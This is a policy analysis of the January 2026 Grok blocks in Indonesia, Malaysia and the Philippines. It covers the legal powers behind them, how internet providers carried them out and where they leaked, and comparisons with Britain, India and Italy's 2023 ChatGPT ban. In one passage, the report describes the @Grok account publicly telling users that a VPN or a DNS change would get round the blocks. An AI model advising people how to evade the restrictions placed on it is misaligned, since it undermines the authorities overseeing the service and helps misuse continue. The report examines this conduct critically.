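Religion may also have played an indirect part that Trajano's argument doesn't address. She credits the three governments' experience in restricting platforms, and some of that experience came from years of blocking pornography and gambling. Religious conservatism is one likely reason those programmes exist, so it may have led, long before January, to the laws and routines that officials later used against Grok. That seems more plausible than a sudden religious reaction to the images.

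Trajano's commentary also wrongly describes Washington as quarrelling with London over a British ban on Grok. Britain had not banned Grok, and the commentary later mentions a "proposed ban". The mistake seems to have been introduced during editing, because the original version, the Lowy Institute's *What the Grok bans in Southeast Asia tell us about AI governance*, refers only to a row "over banning Grok". The correct facts support one of her main points, that Southeast Asia moved before the West.

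### Deciding without a court

Britain and Malaysia make the best comparison for the effect of legal powers, because their regulators acted in much the same way until 9 January. By then, Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), and Malaysia's MCMC had each demanded an explanation from X and received a reply. MCMC blocked Grok on 11 January, and Ofcom opened an investigation the next day.

Under Britain's Online Safety Act, Ofcom must gather evidence, issue a provisional decision and let the company respond before reaching a final one. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, when a company keeps failing to comply, it can ask a court to make internet providers block a site. In an update on 3 February, Ofcom (2026) said that investigations typically take months, that the law sets "a high bar" for a block,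 and that it would be unlikely to seek one routinely because of the effect on freedom of expression.

Ofcom had a faster route in theory. Lorna Woods, a professor of internet law at Essex University, told the BBC that it could apply to a court straight away, but only in "rare circumstances", according to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. A judge would still have had to agree, whereas MCMC needed no agreement from outside the government.

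Politicians also had very different roles in the three states and in Britain. A minister who wants to look decisive can act much faster when the decision is their own. According to Bernama, Fahmi said he had personally ordered the restriction of Grok after reading MCMC's report. Hafid announced Indonesia's block herself, and in the Philippines Aguda said he was following the president's direction to prevent harm in advance. British ministers promised to support Ofcom but left the decision to the regulator. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) said this had "slightly removed" the matter from the political arena.

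This explains why Britain was slow, but not why India was. The Indian government can order blocks under Section 69A of the Information Technology Act without prior court approval. An official normally notifies the company and a committee reviews the request, but emergency rules allow a block without notice (Verfassungsblog, 2026). Section 69A covers grounds such as national security and public order, so it is an awkward fit for sexual images, but the government can also issue blocking notices under Section 79 of the Act, which JURIST's *India dispatch* (2025) calls a "parallel mechanism".

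India had used that second route against sexual content six months earlier. In July 2025 it ordered 25 streaming services blocked, including Ullu and ALTT, for obscene and in some cases pornographic material, according to The Week's *ALTT ULLU among 25 OTT apps banned for obscene vulgar content* (2025). Storyboard18, which covers the media business, reports that the order went to internet providers and cited Section 79. India did not block Grok, even though it could have done so without a court, had recently blocked other services this way, and had a government that objected to obscenity.

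The Philippines is a difficult case for the opposite reason. Its officials relied on a repealed law and on a statute that no longer contained a blocking power, yet they had Grok cut off within a day. They had a telecoms regulator willing to give the order and providers used to obeying the regulator. The important difference between the three states and Britain may therefore be whether officials expect anyone to stop them, more than what the law permits.

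### Practice in blocking, and India's other options

Experience with restricting online content probably helped the three countries act quickly. According to reports Trajano links to, Indonesia had removed 380,000 pieces of pornographic content and Malaysia had blocked over 5,000 gambling sites since 2022. The Philippine regulator had experience from its crypto cases. Staff in all three countries already knew whom to instruct and how.

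India had the same kind of practice, so something else must explain the different result, possibly the type of target. Most of the 25 services that India blocked were small streaming companies, while X is a global platform that was already fighting the Indian government in court. JURIST reported in October 2025 that X would challenge a ruling by the Karnataka High Court over free speech. Indonesia, by contrast, had already blocked large foreign platforms, including PayPal and Steam.

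A more likely reason is that India had another way to put pressure on X, which partly worked. According to The Wire (2026), X is normally not liable in India for what its users post, provided it takes due care. In its notice, the ministry threatened to remove that protection, which would have exposed the company and its responsible officers to legal action. It also demanded a full review of how Grok handles prompts and images.

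On 11 January, the day Malaysia blocked Grok, Indian government sources said that X had admitted its mistake. X had removed about 3,500 pieces of content and more than 600 accounts, and had promised to comply with Indian law, according to The Hitavada's *X accepts mistake, removes 600 accounts; assures compliance* (2026). Deccan Herald's *X platform complies with IT Rules 2021, geo-blocks adult content in India* reported that X geoblocked adult content in India after further pressure.

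X's deletion of 3,500 items was a small concession when @Grok was producing thousands of sexualised images an hour, and it did not prevent new ones. But it gave Indian officials a result to announce, whereas MCMC had received replies about user reporting, which it had already rejected. India's much larger population may also have made X keener to settle, though no published account of the negotiations establishes that. If this explanation is right, the countries that blocked Grok did so partly because they had asked the company to act and got nothing useful.

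### Child protection as a political priority

All three governments made protecting children central to their case for blocking Grok. *Indonesia temporarily bans Grok amid efforts to bolster child protection* (Indra, 2026) connects Indonesia's block to a new regulation on children's online safety. According to a MARKETECH APAC headline, Hafid had said in December that restrictions on children's use of social media would begin in March 2026.

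Malaysia was preparing a similar policy. On the day he defended the Grok block, Fahmi said his ministry hoped to secure the platforms' cooperation by the middle of 2026, so Ang is premature in writing that Malaysia had banned under-16s from social media the year before. Philippine officials put the most emphasis on children. Newsbytes.PH reported that Paraiso told reporters young people could use Grok because it was open to everyone, so he was worried about children as users as well as victims.

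Willingness to confront large platforms over children does not explain which states blocked Grok first. Few governments had done more than Australia's to show that willingness. Its ban on social media for under-16s was already in force, and Ang reports that Meta had closed 550,000 accounts to comply. Yet Shareef lists Australia among the countries that had expressed concern or opened inquiries without restricting access to Grok. Britain also has a demanding law on children's safety online, but its regulator was still gathering evidence.

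Concern for children may have made the blocks easier to defend, especially to people who would otherwise object to censorship. But nearly every government that responded to Grok expressed the same concern, so it can't explain why only some of them blocked it.

### Blocking Grok and leaving X open

Sabar had threatened to block both Grok and X, but none of the three governments blocked X. Fahmi stressed that Malaysia's restriction applied only to Grok. In the Philippines, Aguda said Grok had a small following compared with ChatGPT and Claude, according to Interaksyon.

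Blocking Grok but not X caused little disruption. People who lost the Grok website could use another chatbot, while journalists, businesses and politicians who rely on X kept their accounts. A government could also restore Grok later. Aguda's remark is the only direct evidence that an official had thought about this, and he made it in passing. Still, all three governments chose to block only Grok, and Indonesia did so after threatening to block X.

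British law made this option much harder to use. The Online Safety Act covers services where users share material with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. A chatbot that talks to one user at a time may fall outside it. Ofcom therefore said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by standalone Grok, and could only consider whether the service had proper age checks for pornography. Its investigation concerned X, so the debate about a block in Britain was mostly about blocking X.

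Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, was also talking about X when he ruled out a ban. A government that thinks it must either block a major social network or send another letter will usually send the letter. Southeast Asian officials saw that they could block Grok without blocking X, although this left open the part of the service where the public scandal had begun.

The low risk of blocking Grok can't be a complete explanation, because India could have blocked it too. But it helps explain why the Philippines was willing to act with so little local evidence. Few Filipinos used the service, so blocking it carried little political risk, and DICT could lift the block within days if xAI offered something.

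### Washington's threats to Britain

Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, said on 9 January that he had asked for "all options to be on the table". The next day Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican member of the US House of Representatives, called for sanctions on Britain if it banned X. On 12 January Starmer told Labour lawmakers that if X could not control Grok, "we will".

The State Department replied in similar terms on 13 January, when Sarah Rogers, its under secretary for public diplomacy, told the British channel GB News that "nothing is off the table" if Britain banned X. The Washington Examiner's *US issues stark warning to UK over potential ban of Musk’s X*, citing the Telegraph, reports that the options included barring British officials from travelling to the United States. Eastern Eye, also citing the Telegraph, describes plans to question or subpoena Ofcom staff who entered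 the country.

Rogers argued that Britain was singling out X for its politics, since other AI tools could produce similar pictures. She also accused Britain of "contemplating a Russia-style X ban, to protect them from bikini images", as quoted in The Independent's *US warns UK against ‘Russia-style’ ban on Musk’s X*. Undressing software did exist long before Grok, so her point about other tools has some merit. But those tools did not publish the results under the victim's own post, and the images at issue included sexualised pictures of children.

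Liz Kendall, Britain's technology secretary, had already rejected the free-speech objection in the House of Commons, saying the government's aim was to tackle violence against women and girls. Techdirt's *State Department Threatens UK Over Grok Investigation* (2026) accused the US government of hypocrisy because it had passed a law to ban TikTok, an app with 170 million American users, and the Supreme Court had unanimously upheld the law.

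The American government was not entirely united either. David Lammy, a senior British minister, said Vice President JD Vance agreed with him that sexualised deepfakes were "entirely unacceptable", according to Fortune. That is Lammy's account of a private meeting, and Vance could have held that view and still opposed a ban.

The dates give little support to the idea that other countries held back because they had seen how Washington treated Britain. Solomon ruled out a Canadian ban three days before Rogers spoke. Ofcom opened its investigation after Luna's call for sanctions and continued it after Rogers's interview. The European Commission opened a formal investigation nearly two weeks later. The Philippines, a treaty ally of the United States, blocked Grok three days after the interview.

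Washington's threats did not stop governments from investigating X or blocking Grok. They may have made a full block of X less attractive, particularly in Britain, but Ofcom was months away from the point where it would normally consider one. The legal obstacles it faced would have prevented a quick block even without the threats.

### How much three cases can prove

The best explanation is that officials in all three countries could have a service cut off quickly without asking a court, and were willing to block Grok while leaving X alone. British officials had no such power and found it very difficult to act against Grok separately from X. Imitation explains much of the Philippine decision, and perhaps the exact day of Malaysia's. Long experience with blocking made the blocks easier to carry out. Religious conservatism may help explain how that experience began, but it does not predict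 well which countries would act in January.

India is still the hardest case to explain, because it could have blocked Grok as Indonesia did. X's concessions may have made a block unnecessary, but that is an inference from the order of events. Indian officials have not said publicly that they considered blocking Grok and decided against it.

Chance and timing may also matter more than these explanations allow. Complaints became widespread around the New Year, and xAI announced its broader restriction on @Grok on 14 January, so a government that wanted to block Grok over its original behaviour had roughly two weeks to do it. Ofcom called the change "a welcome development" the following day, and other regulators could reasonably wait to see whether it worked. Some of the countries that never blocked Grok might have done so if xAI had not restricted @Grok until February.

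Three cases are too few to distinguish between six explanations, particularly when the three countries are neighbours and share most of the relevant characteristics. Their officials' statements don't settle the matter, because ministers give reasons that will sound good in public. A minister is unlikely to announce that Grok was an easy target, and Aguda came close only because a reporter asked. Records of what MCMC and Fahmi discussed between X's reply on 9 January and the block on 11 January would be better evidence, as would any messages between Jakarta and Kuala Lumpur that weekend.

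## How the blocks worked on the network and where they leaked

All three governments sent their orders to internet providers, so the blocks were limited to what providers could do. The day before the Philippine block, Aguda told reporters that the government had no "push button" for cutting off Grok and that each provider would have to do it separately, according to The Global Filipino Magazine's *PH gov’t moves to block Grok as officials flag deepfake risks*.

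The blocks stopped some people from opening the Grok website or app but not others, and Grok on X kept working in all three countries.

### Where a provider can interrupt a connection

Opening the Grok website on a phone involves four steps, which together usually take less than a second:

1. The phone looks up the site's name. It sends a query to a DNS server, usually one that the user's internet provider runs, and receives the numerical address of a computer.
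2. The phone contacts that address, and the provider's equipment carries the traffic.
3. The phone and the site set up encryption. The phone's opening message normally contains the site's name in readable form, because one computer can host many sites and has to select the right one.
4. The phone and the site exchange everything else in encrypted form, including the user's prompts and any pictures.

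An app does the same, except that its developer has built the names into it. A provider can interfere at any of the first three steps.

DNS blocking happens during the lookup. It costs providers little because they already run the servers, but it affects only people who use those servers. A phone that sends its lookups to another company, such as Google or Cloudflare, still gets the correct address.

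A provider can instead refuse to carry traffic to the service's numerical address, which users can't get around by switching to a different lookup service. But many unrelated sites may share one address, so the provider can easily block some of them by accident, and the blocked service can move to a new address.

Inspection happens at the third step, when the provider's equipment reads the site's name in the opening message and breaks the connection if the name is on a list. This is more precise than blocking an address, but the provider needs inspection equipment on every route out of its network. Newer forms of encryption can also hide the name.

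A VPN can get around all three methods, because the provider sees only an encrypted connection to the VPN company. The provider can try to block VPNs too, but there are many.

Governments can also ask Apple and Google to remove an app from their stores in a particular country. Removal stops new downloads there, but it doesn't delete the copies people already have or affect the website. Ashri reports that several US senators asked both companies to remove X and Grok. A similar request from the three governments could have complemented their orders to internet providers, because a VPN does not normally change the country of someone's app store account.

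### Malaysia's usual method, and the one it abandoned

MCMC did not explain how providers were to restrict Grok, but they probably used DNS blocking, their normal method. The evidence comes from the Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI), which collects tests that volunteers run on their own connections. When someone looks up a banned site in Malaysia, the provider generally returns the address of a different computer (Xynou, 2023, *Malaysia blocked MalaysiaNow and website of former MP*). MCMC maintains that computer (Sinar Project, 2026, *Internet Censorship Update*). Sinar Project, a Malaysian civic technology group, found at least five providers blocking a land-ownership site this way in March 2026, less than two months after MCMC restored access to Grok.

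Malaysian providers have not always applied such blocks consistently. Between June 2023 and September 2024, OONI confirmed blocks of the news site MalaysiaNow on only 4 of the 25 networks that volunteers tested. Only one of the four showed continuous signs of blocking, and some tests still got through on it. OONI also found a former member of parliament's website blocked on 6 of 25 networks. Providers may have been more careful with Grok because MCMC announced that order publicly.

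In 2024 MCMC tried to stop people from using other companies' lookup services to avoid DNS blocks. It told providers to redirect queries meant for Google or Cloudflare to their own servers, which could then give the false answer. Sinar Project detected two large providers, Maxis and TIME, doing this on 5 August 2024. *DNS Hijacking in Malaysia* (Afifi, 2024) reports that by September some providers were also blocking encrypted lookups, which are harder to redirect.

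The redirection affected far more than the banned sites, because it interfered with every lookup sent to the outside services. Afifi describes problems with hotel Wi-Fi and remotely monitored online exams. After a public backlash, the government suspended the plan on 8 September 2024. In March 2026, Sinar Project still described it as reversed, so MCMC probably blocked Grok without the measure that would have closed the easiest way around a DNS block.

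Italy has tried to close the same gap by pressuring DNS providers. It fined Cloudflare €14 million for refusing to block pirate sites through its DNS service, according to the Fortune newsletter *Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily block Grok* (Nusca, 2026).

### Indonesia's national filter

Indonesia has much stronger tools. Komdigi keeps a national blocklist, Trust Positif, which providers must apply. Since 2015 the ministry has also required home and mobile providers to redirect ordinary lookups to their own servers, a practice Malaysia gave up after a few weeks. Some Indonesian providers block encrypted lookups too.

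Around April 2022 the ministry began to add traffic inspection, starting with the mobile networks. A 2023 ministry report describes the system. Equipment inside the provider's network copies a user's traffic and sends the copy to central machines, which check whether the site is on the blocklist. If it is, the machines send a forged "reset" message to both the phone and the site, which ends the connection. If the connection is unencrypted, they can redirect the user to a national block page instead. In July 2024 the ministry told providers to send their international traffic through licensed carriers, which would put more of it through the filter.

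If Grok's website was on the list and the filter worked as the ministry describes, users should not have been able to open it just by switching to another lookup service, though a VPN should still have worked.

### The certificate error in the Philippines

After the NTC's order, Globe Telecom was still working with DICT on "some clarifications regarding implementation", while its rival PLDT said it would comply, according to a Bloomberg story carried by ThePrint. Under the anti-piracy rules of IPOPHL, the Philippine intellectual property office, providers can block a site by domain name, IP address or URL.

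An error message gives the best clue to what Globe did. On 16 January, people who tried to open the Grok website through Globe got a warning that their connection was not private. The warning named a certificate from "forbiddenaccess.globe.com.ph", BitPinas reported. A certificate is a digital document that a site uses to prove it owns its name. The users' browsers had connected to a Globe computer instead of Grok, and that computer's certificate was for a different name.

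DNS blocking would produce this result. Globe could instead have redirected the traffic after a correct lookup, but a false lookup is the simpler explanation. Block pages also have a drawback on encrypted sites. Globe had apparently set up a page for blocked sites, but users saw a security warning first, which they could easily mistake for a fault with their phone.

### Why providers couldn't single out Grok on X

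When someone tags @Grok, their phone sends an ordinary post to X without connecting to the Grok website, and the company's computers process the request. The internet provider sees an encrypted connection to X. It can't read the post, see the picture or tell which function of X the person is using.

The provider could therefore block all of X, but it could not reliably block only the photo-editing feature. None of the three governments blocked X. This left a large gap in Indonesia alone, where X had 25.2 million users in early 2025, according to DataReportal figures that Ashri cites.

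Providers can sometimes block one function of a service if the company runs it under a separate domain name. Komdigi did this to Wikipedia from 25 February to 30 April 2026, after Wikipedia's parent foundation failed to register under Regulation 5. People could not sign in or create accounts because Komdigi had blocked the address that handled logins. It could do so only because the foundation ran logins under their own domain name.

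Parts of Grok on X may have worked in a similar way. BitPinas reported that some people using the X app in the Philippines saw a "Connection Issue" notice when they opened its chatbot features. The app may have been fetching those features from an address that providers had blocked, although an ordinary fault at X would look the same. Even if the block disabled the chat window, it would not have stopped @Grok, whose replies reach users as normal posts.

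On the day of the Philippine block, Paraiso, the head of CICC, told Bloomberg that Grok was still accessible on X and "that's the challenge for us", because the government could only block websites (Venzon (2026), in *Philippines joins Malaysia and Indonesia in blocking Grok*). The government could have blocked all of X, which is also a website, but to remove only Grok from X, it needed the company to impose a geoblock or change the tool for everyone. Officials planned talks with X but had not specified whether they also wanted the assistant inside X disabled, according to Campaign Asia's *Philippines follows Indonesia, Malaysia to ban Grok over AI deepfakes*.

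### What reporters could still open

Several journalists tried to use Grok after the blocks began. The table shows what they found.

| Country and date | Who tested | Website | App | Grok on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia, 12 January | TRP | Blocked | Blocked | Worked |
| Indonesia, 12 January | Ashri | Worked | Not reported | Worked |
| Indonesia, mid-January | The Guardian | Worked without a VPN | Failed | Worked |
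| Philippines, 16 January | BitPinas | Blocked on Globe | Not reported | Worked, with some faults in the X app |

Indonesia's block leaked the most in these tests, even though its government has the most advanced filter. The newspaper Kompas tried Grok at 7 a.m. on Monday 12 January, two days after Hafid's announcement, and got answers on both the website and X. Ashri mentions suspicions that the block leaked because it was only a few days old and because people were using VPNs. But The Guardian opened the website in Indonesia without a VPN. It could not use the app, but @Grok was still answering Indonesian accounts on X.

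The wording of the announcement may explain part of this. Hafid spoke of cutting off access to the "aplikasi Grok" (Grok application), so some providers may have thought the order covered only the app. But Indonesians often use "aplikasi" for online services in general, and Hafid never listed the services she meant. Or the ministry may not yet have added the website to its list, or the reporters' connections may have bypassed the filter. *Grok blocked* (2026), from the newsletter Nusantara Notes, also describes still being able to use Grok on X that Monday and calls it unclear how the government was carrying out the restriction.

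The Malaysian block seems to have worked better on Grok's website and app than on X. AFP's *Malaysia and Indonesia suspend access to Elon Musk’s Grok AI* reports that a reporter in Kuala Lumpur got no response from Grok on Sunday 11 January, but doesn't specify whether the reporter used the website, the app or X. The next day, TRP's *MCMC Has Temporarily Blocked Musk’s Grok AI (But Not Quite)* (2026) found that providers had blocked the website and app, but Grok on X worked in a browser and on a phone.

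TRP's explanation for this is less reliable than its test, because it relied partly on the chatbot's own answers, which gave a VPN as the reason for the access. TRP added that a different lookup service could be responsible. Users needed neither to reach Grok on X, because MCMC had not blocked X.

Some of the restrictions that people noticed during the blocks were not caused by the blocks. Law (2026) reported in *MCMC Wants To Meet With X To Talk About Temporary Suspension* that Malaysia's ban seemed to apply only to explicit requests, while family-friendly ones still went through. An internet provider can't sort encrypted requests in this way, so the refusals must have come from xAI's own filters or its limits on users who don't pay. Kompas similarly found that only paying subscribers on X could freely make and edit images, a limit xAI had introduced on 9 January, before any government had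 blocked Grok.

After Indonesia announced its block, many X users there complained that direct messages had stopped working, and some had trouble posting comments. The block may have caused these problems, which would mean it affected parts of X that the government had not said it was blocking. But X also has technical faults of its own, and the complaints don't show the cause.

Each of these tests covers one person's connection at one moment. They are good evidence that Grok on X remained available, because every test of it got the same result. They are much weaker evidence about the website and app, where the result could vary with the provider or the day.

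### Grok's own remarks about the blocks

Some of the best-known evidence that the blocks leaked came from Grok. The @Grok account posted on X, "Still here! That DNS block in Malaysia is pretty lightweight", and added that using a VPN or changing the DNS settings would get around it. Campaign Asia repeated the remark from The Guardian. Nusca quotes another post in which the account apologised for the inconvenience and suggested that a VPN "might help bypass the restriction".

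A chatbot has no special knowledge of what Malaysian providers have done to their networks. It generates a likely answer from its training and from any posts or articles it retrieves, which could easily have included news about Malaysia's earlier DNS blocks. The remark fits OONI's evidence about Malaysia's usual method and may well be right, but measurements of the Grok block would be needed to confirm it. @Grok's ability to reply to a Malaysian user is also not evidence of how strong the block was, because X was open throughout.

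The posts still matter as conduct because a company-run account was publicly suggesting ways around government orders while officials waited for the company to cooperate. Under the broad reading of Indonesia's Regulation 5 that the Electronic Frontier Foundation had warned about, suggesting a VPN could itself have been a violation.

### The missing measurements

OONI and Sinar Project don't seem to have published any network measurements of the Grok blocks. Sinar Project's entry on the Malaysian block, by Yusof, summarizes news coverage and includes no test results. OONI's raw data is public, so researchers could still check whether volunteers tested the Grok website that month, and on which networks.

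There also seem to be no published figures on VPN demand during the three blocks. Campaign Asia reports that people in all three countries were using VPNs and other workarounds to reach Grok, but it gives no numbers. Cloudflare Radar's data on internet traffic trends by country and download counts for the Grok app might help fill the gap, though none of the press reports on these leaks cite either.

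A count of new VPN downloads would include people who wanted a VPN for other reasons, such as watching foreign television or avoiding other blocks, and would leave out anyone who already had one. A fall in traffic to the Grok website could mean that people had stopped making sexual images or that they had moved to X. xAI has the most useful records, because it could compare the number of requests for sexual images from each country before and during the block.

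### A worked example with invented numbers

Without real data, an example with invented numbers can at least show which quantities matter. Suppose people in one country intend to make 1,000 requests for non-consensual sexual deepfakes in a day, and that providers block the website and app perfectly.

| Route | Intended requests | Requests still possible by the same route |
|---|---|---|
| @Grok account | 450 | 450 |
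| "Edit image" button | 150 | 150 |
| Grok website | 150 | 0 |
| Grok app | 250 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 |

The block seems to prevent 400 requests, or 40%, but some of the people behind them will look for another way. Suppose 100 of those requests get through with a VPN or another workaround, 200 move to X, and the people behind the remaining 100 give up or use another company's tool. Grok then receives 600 + 100 + 200 = 900 requests, so a perfect block on two of the four routes has cut the total by only 10%.

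The block prevents a much larger share of these requests from succeeding if the company also restricts Grok on X. Suppose its filters refuse 90% of the requests on X but none on the website or app. Without a government block, 60 of the 600 requests on X succeed, along with all 400 on the website and app, for a total of 460. With the block, 800 requests go to X, where 80 succeed, and another 100 succeed through workarounds, for a total of 180. The block therefore prevents 280 of 460 requests from succeeding, or about 61%.

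This second case resembles the situation after 14 January, when @Grok largely ignored requests for bikini edits but standalone Grok still produced sexual content. At that point, blocking the website and app covered the routes that xAI had left open. Indonesia and Malaysia had imposed their blocks a few days earlier, when people could more easily turn to X instead. The Philippine block began on 16 January, so it may have been the best timed of the three, despite its legal weaknesses.

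The example unrealistically treats every request as equally harmful. An edit that @Grok posts under a woman's photograph can reach her friends and employer immediately, while an image from the app may stay on one person's phone. But images from the app could be much more explicit, and their makers could share them later.

It also counts only requests from inside the country. A person in Brazil or the United States could still use Grok to edit a photograph of a JKT48 singer while Indonesia was blocking it, and the result could appear on X, where Indonesians would see it. The blocks restricted users in the three countries, but they probably left many victims there just as exposed to users elsewhere.

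### Whether a leaky block is worth imposing

Nana Nwachukwu, an AI governance researcher at Trinity College Dublin, thinks such blocks achieve little because people can use VPNs or switch to other tools. Nuurrianti Jalli, who studies digital media in Southeast Asia, replies that a block can still reduce casual misuse and pressure the company.

There is good evidence that substitutes for Grok existed. Septiaji Eko Nugroho, who leads the Indonesian anti-hoax group Mafindo, told Kompas that University of Florida research had identified 19 "nudification" apps. He supported the Grok block and wanted the government to block those apps too. When Kompas asked mainstream chatbots for a bikini edit, ChatGPT raised concerns about sexualised clothing and the subject's age, while Gemini responded to the request.

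Trajano also worries that blocks by individual countries could push harmful content into less regulated spaces. A specialist undressing app may have no safety staff and no office that a government can contact, whereas officials could summon xAI to a meeting.

Jalli's point about casual misuse is still persuasive in general. Many people who joined the surge on X probably would not have paid for a VPN or searched for a specialist app. A small obstacle can therefore stop a lot of misuse, even if it does not stop a determined person.

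The three blocks, however, put that obstacle in the wrong place for casual users. They made it harder to open the website or app, but people could still tag @Grok under a stranger's photograph, which took the least effort. Until xAI restricted @Grok, the blocks could have had little effect on the kind of misuse Jalli had in mind.

Her argument about pressure doesn't depend on the block working perfectly. Adila Alfa Krisnadhi, who heads an AI degree programme at the University of Indonesia, supported the block but told Kompas it was not enough, because the lasting solution was for the company to build technical limits into Grok. He thought this was entirely possible but doubted that the company wanted to. If he is right, a block is mainly useful for persuading the company to add those limits.

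Leaving X open also limited that pressure, because X could still show advertisements and sell subscriptions in all three countries, including those that gave access to Grok's image tools. The company lost some users of Grok's website and app, but the damage to its reputation and the risk that larger countries would follow probably mattered more to it.

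## What earlier national bans achieved

Italy's ChatGPT ban is much better documented than the Grok blocks. Italians lost access for four weeks in spring 2023, and economists compared their work with that of people in neighbouring countries. The case also shows what a company will change to get back into a country, which is a separate question from whether people there stopped using the service.

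### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 the president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an emergency order against OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The order used a power in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to temporarily restrict OpenAI's processing of personal data in Italy. The Garante's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), a later decision in the case, lists some of the reasons. ChatGPT gave out inaccurate information about people, and OpenAI said the service was for people over 13 but did not check users' ages. The regulator also saw no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train the model.

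The order often described as Italy's block of ChatGPT went to OpenAI, not to internet providers. It took effect on receipt and gave the company 20 days to reply, according to a summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory. OpenAI then cut off Italian users itself. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023).

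This was a geoblock of the whole service, so switching to another lookup service would not have restored access, though a VPN could.

OpenAI wrote to the Garante on 3 April, met its commissioners by video two days later, and asked them to lift the restriction. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set out nine demands. OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April, and the Garante would suspend the restriction once it had:

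- publish a notice explaining how it used personal data for training, including data about people who had never used ChatGPT;
- show that notice to Italian users before they signed up or returned;
- let people object to the use of data that OpenAI had obtained about them elsewhere;
- let people have false information about them corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible;
- stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on consent or "legitimate interest" instead;
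- let users object to training on their own data, if it chose legitimate interest;
- ask Italian users their age and turn away those who said they were under age.

The other two demands had later deadlines. OpenAI had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May. It also had to submit a plan for real age verification by 31 May and begin the verification by 30 September.

### What OpenAI changed and what happened to the fine

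ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, two days before the deadline. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* lists the changes OpenAI reported, including a longer privacy policy, a "welcome back" page linking to it, a way to have inaccurate information erased, and forms for opting out of training.

Italy's action also changed how OpenAI treated people in many other countries. The Garante had asked for most of these tools "at least" for people connecting from Italy, but OpenAI gave the new information to users and non-users across Europe and in some cases outside it, according to a statement by the regulator quoted by the Italian news agency ANSA (2023).

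The changes closely match the Garante's list, and OpenAI made them before the deadline, so the order very probably caused them. But Italy had more leverage than its size suggests, because the GDPR applies throughout the EU and European regulators had set up a joint task force on ChatGPT by the time the service returned. OpenAI had good reason to fear that other countries would follow. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines have no shared law like the GDPR, so xAI could treat each of them separately.

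The demands were also fairly easy to meet. OpenAI could write notices and build forms without retraining its model, and a child could pass the age check by entering a false date of birth. The governments that blocked Grok wanted xAI to stop it from producing a whole category of images, which is technically harder.

The regulator's fine achieved much less than its emergency order. In November 2024, nineteen months after the order, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for training ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and for not being transparent about it, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. OpenAI appealed, and Rome's ordinary court, the Tribunale di Roma (2026), suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

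The judges overturned the fine on a single point of jurisdiction and never considered whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). After more than a year in court, the fine had cost OpenAI only legal fees. Losing access to a national market for four weeks, however, had changed the company's conduct.

### Italian programmers without ChatGPT

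The best-known evidence on what users did comes from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. GitHub records the time and the user's name for public activity, so researchers can see how much people did each day. They can't see whether someone used ChatGPT, so they infer its effect from changes in the work.

Three weeks after the order, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared about 1,800 GitHub users in Italy with 6,400 in Austria and France. They used difference-in-differences, which measures the change in Italy from before the cut-off to after it and subtracts the change in the comparison countries over the same days. This removes anything that affected all three countries equally.

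The main measure was whether a user published a release, a finished version of a program that others can install. On an average day, 2.4% of users did. On 3 and 4 April, the first two working days without ChatGPT, the share in Italy fell by 1.2 percentage points relative to the comparison group, a drop of about half, and then recovered.

The paper's abstract overstates this as a 50% fall in "output". The drop appeared only among users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile. Broader measures of their activity, such as how much code they submitted, showed no significant change. Releases are also rare, so postponing a few could produce a large percentage drop.

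*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) has since replaced that version. It covers more than 36,000 users, adds Spain to the comparison group, and compares the four working days before the cut-off with the four after it. It found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of Italians' work, although they did resolve fewer reported problems. For two days after the cut-off, less experienced users were about 10% more likely to be active. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code that took time to fix, or had been distracting them.

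### Signs that Italians got around the restriction

Both versions of the study also examined whether people evaded the cut-off, using Google's relative measure of search popularity, which here runs from 0 to 100. On the first working day without ChatGPT, searches about VPNs in Italy were 52 points higher than the study's model predicted from other EU countries. They averaged 21 points higher over that week, though most of the rise faded within three days.

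The number of people using Tor, a network that hides a user's location, barely changed overall. But use of its "bridges", unlisted entry points that are harder for a website to recognise, rose by about 9%.

This is good evidence that many Italians looked for a way around the restriction, but weaker evidence that they found one, because people who search for a tool don't always install it and the authors had no daily figures on VPN use. The decline after three days could mean that people had succeeded, as the authors think, or given up. The authors also point out that many employers prohibit VPNs and Tor on work devices, so evasion may have been easier at home.

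### Newer studies of the same four weeks

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covers the whole period when ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy, not just the first few days. It followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, from eight weeks before the cut-off to four weeks after it ended, and matched Italians with similar users elsewhere. Italians' productivity, measured by the number of new projects, code changes and proposed changes, was 6.4% lower during the cut-off and returned to normal afterwards. Among the newest quarter of accounts, it fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after access returned.

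That contradicts the finding that beginners did better without ChatGPT. Bonabi and colleagues think the earlier study was too short to capture how programmers work, but this can't be the whole explanation. When they limited their own analysis to the first week, they found an even larger overall drop of 8.7%, while Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall effect for the same week.

The two teams' results may differ because they defined beginners differently or because they chose different comparison countries. How they measured activity is a less likely reason, because Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether someone was active on a given day but got similar results when they counted actions.

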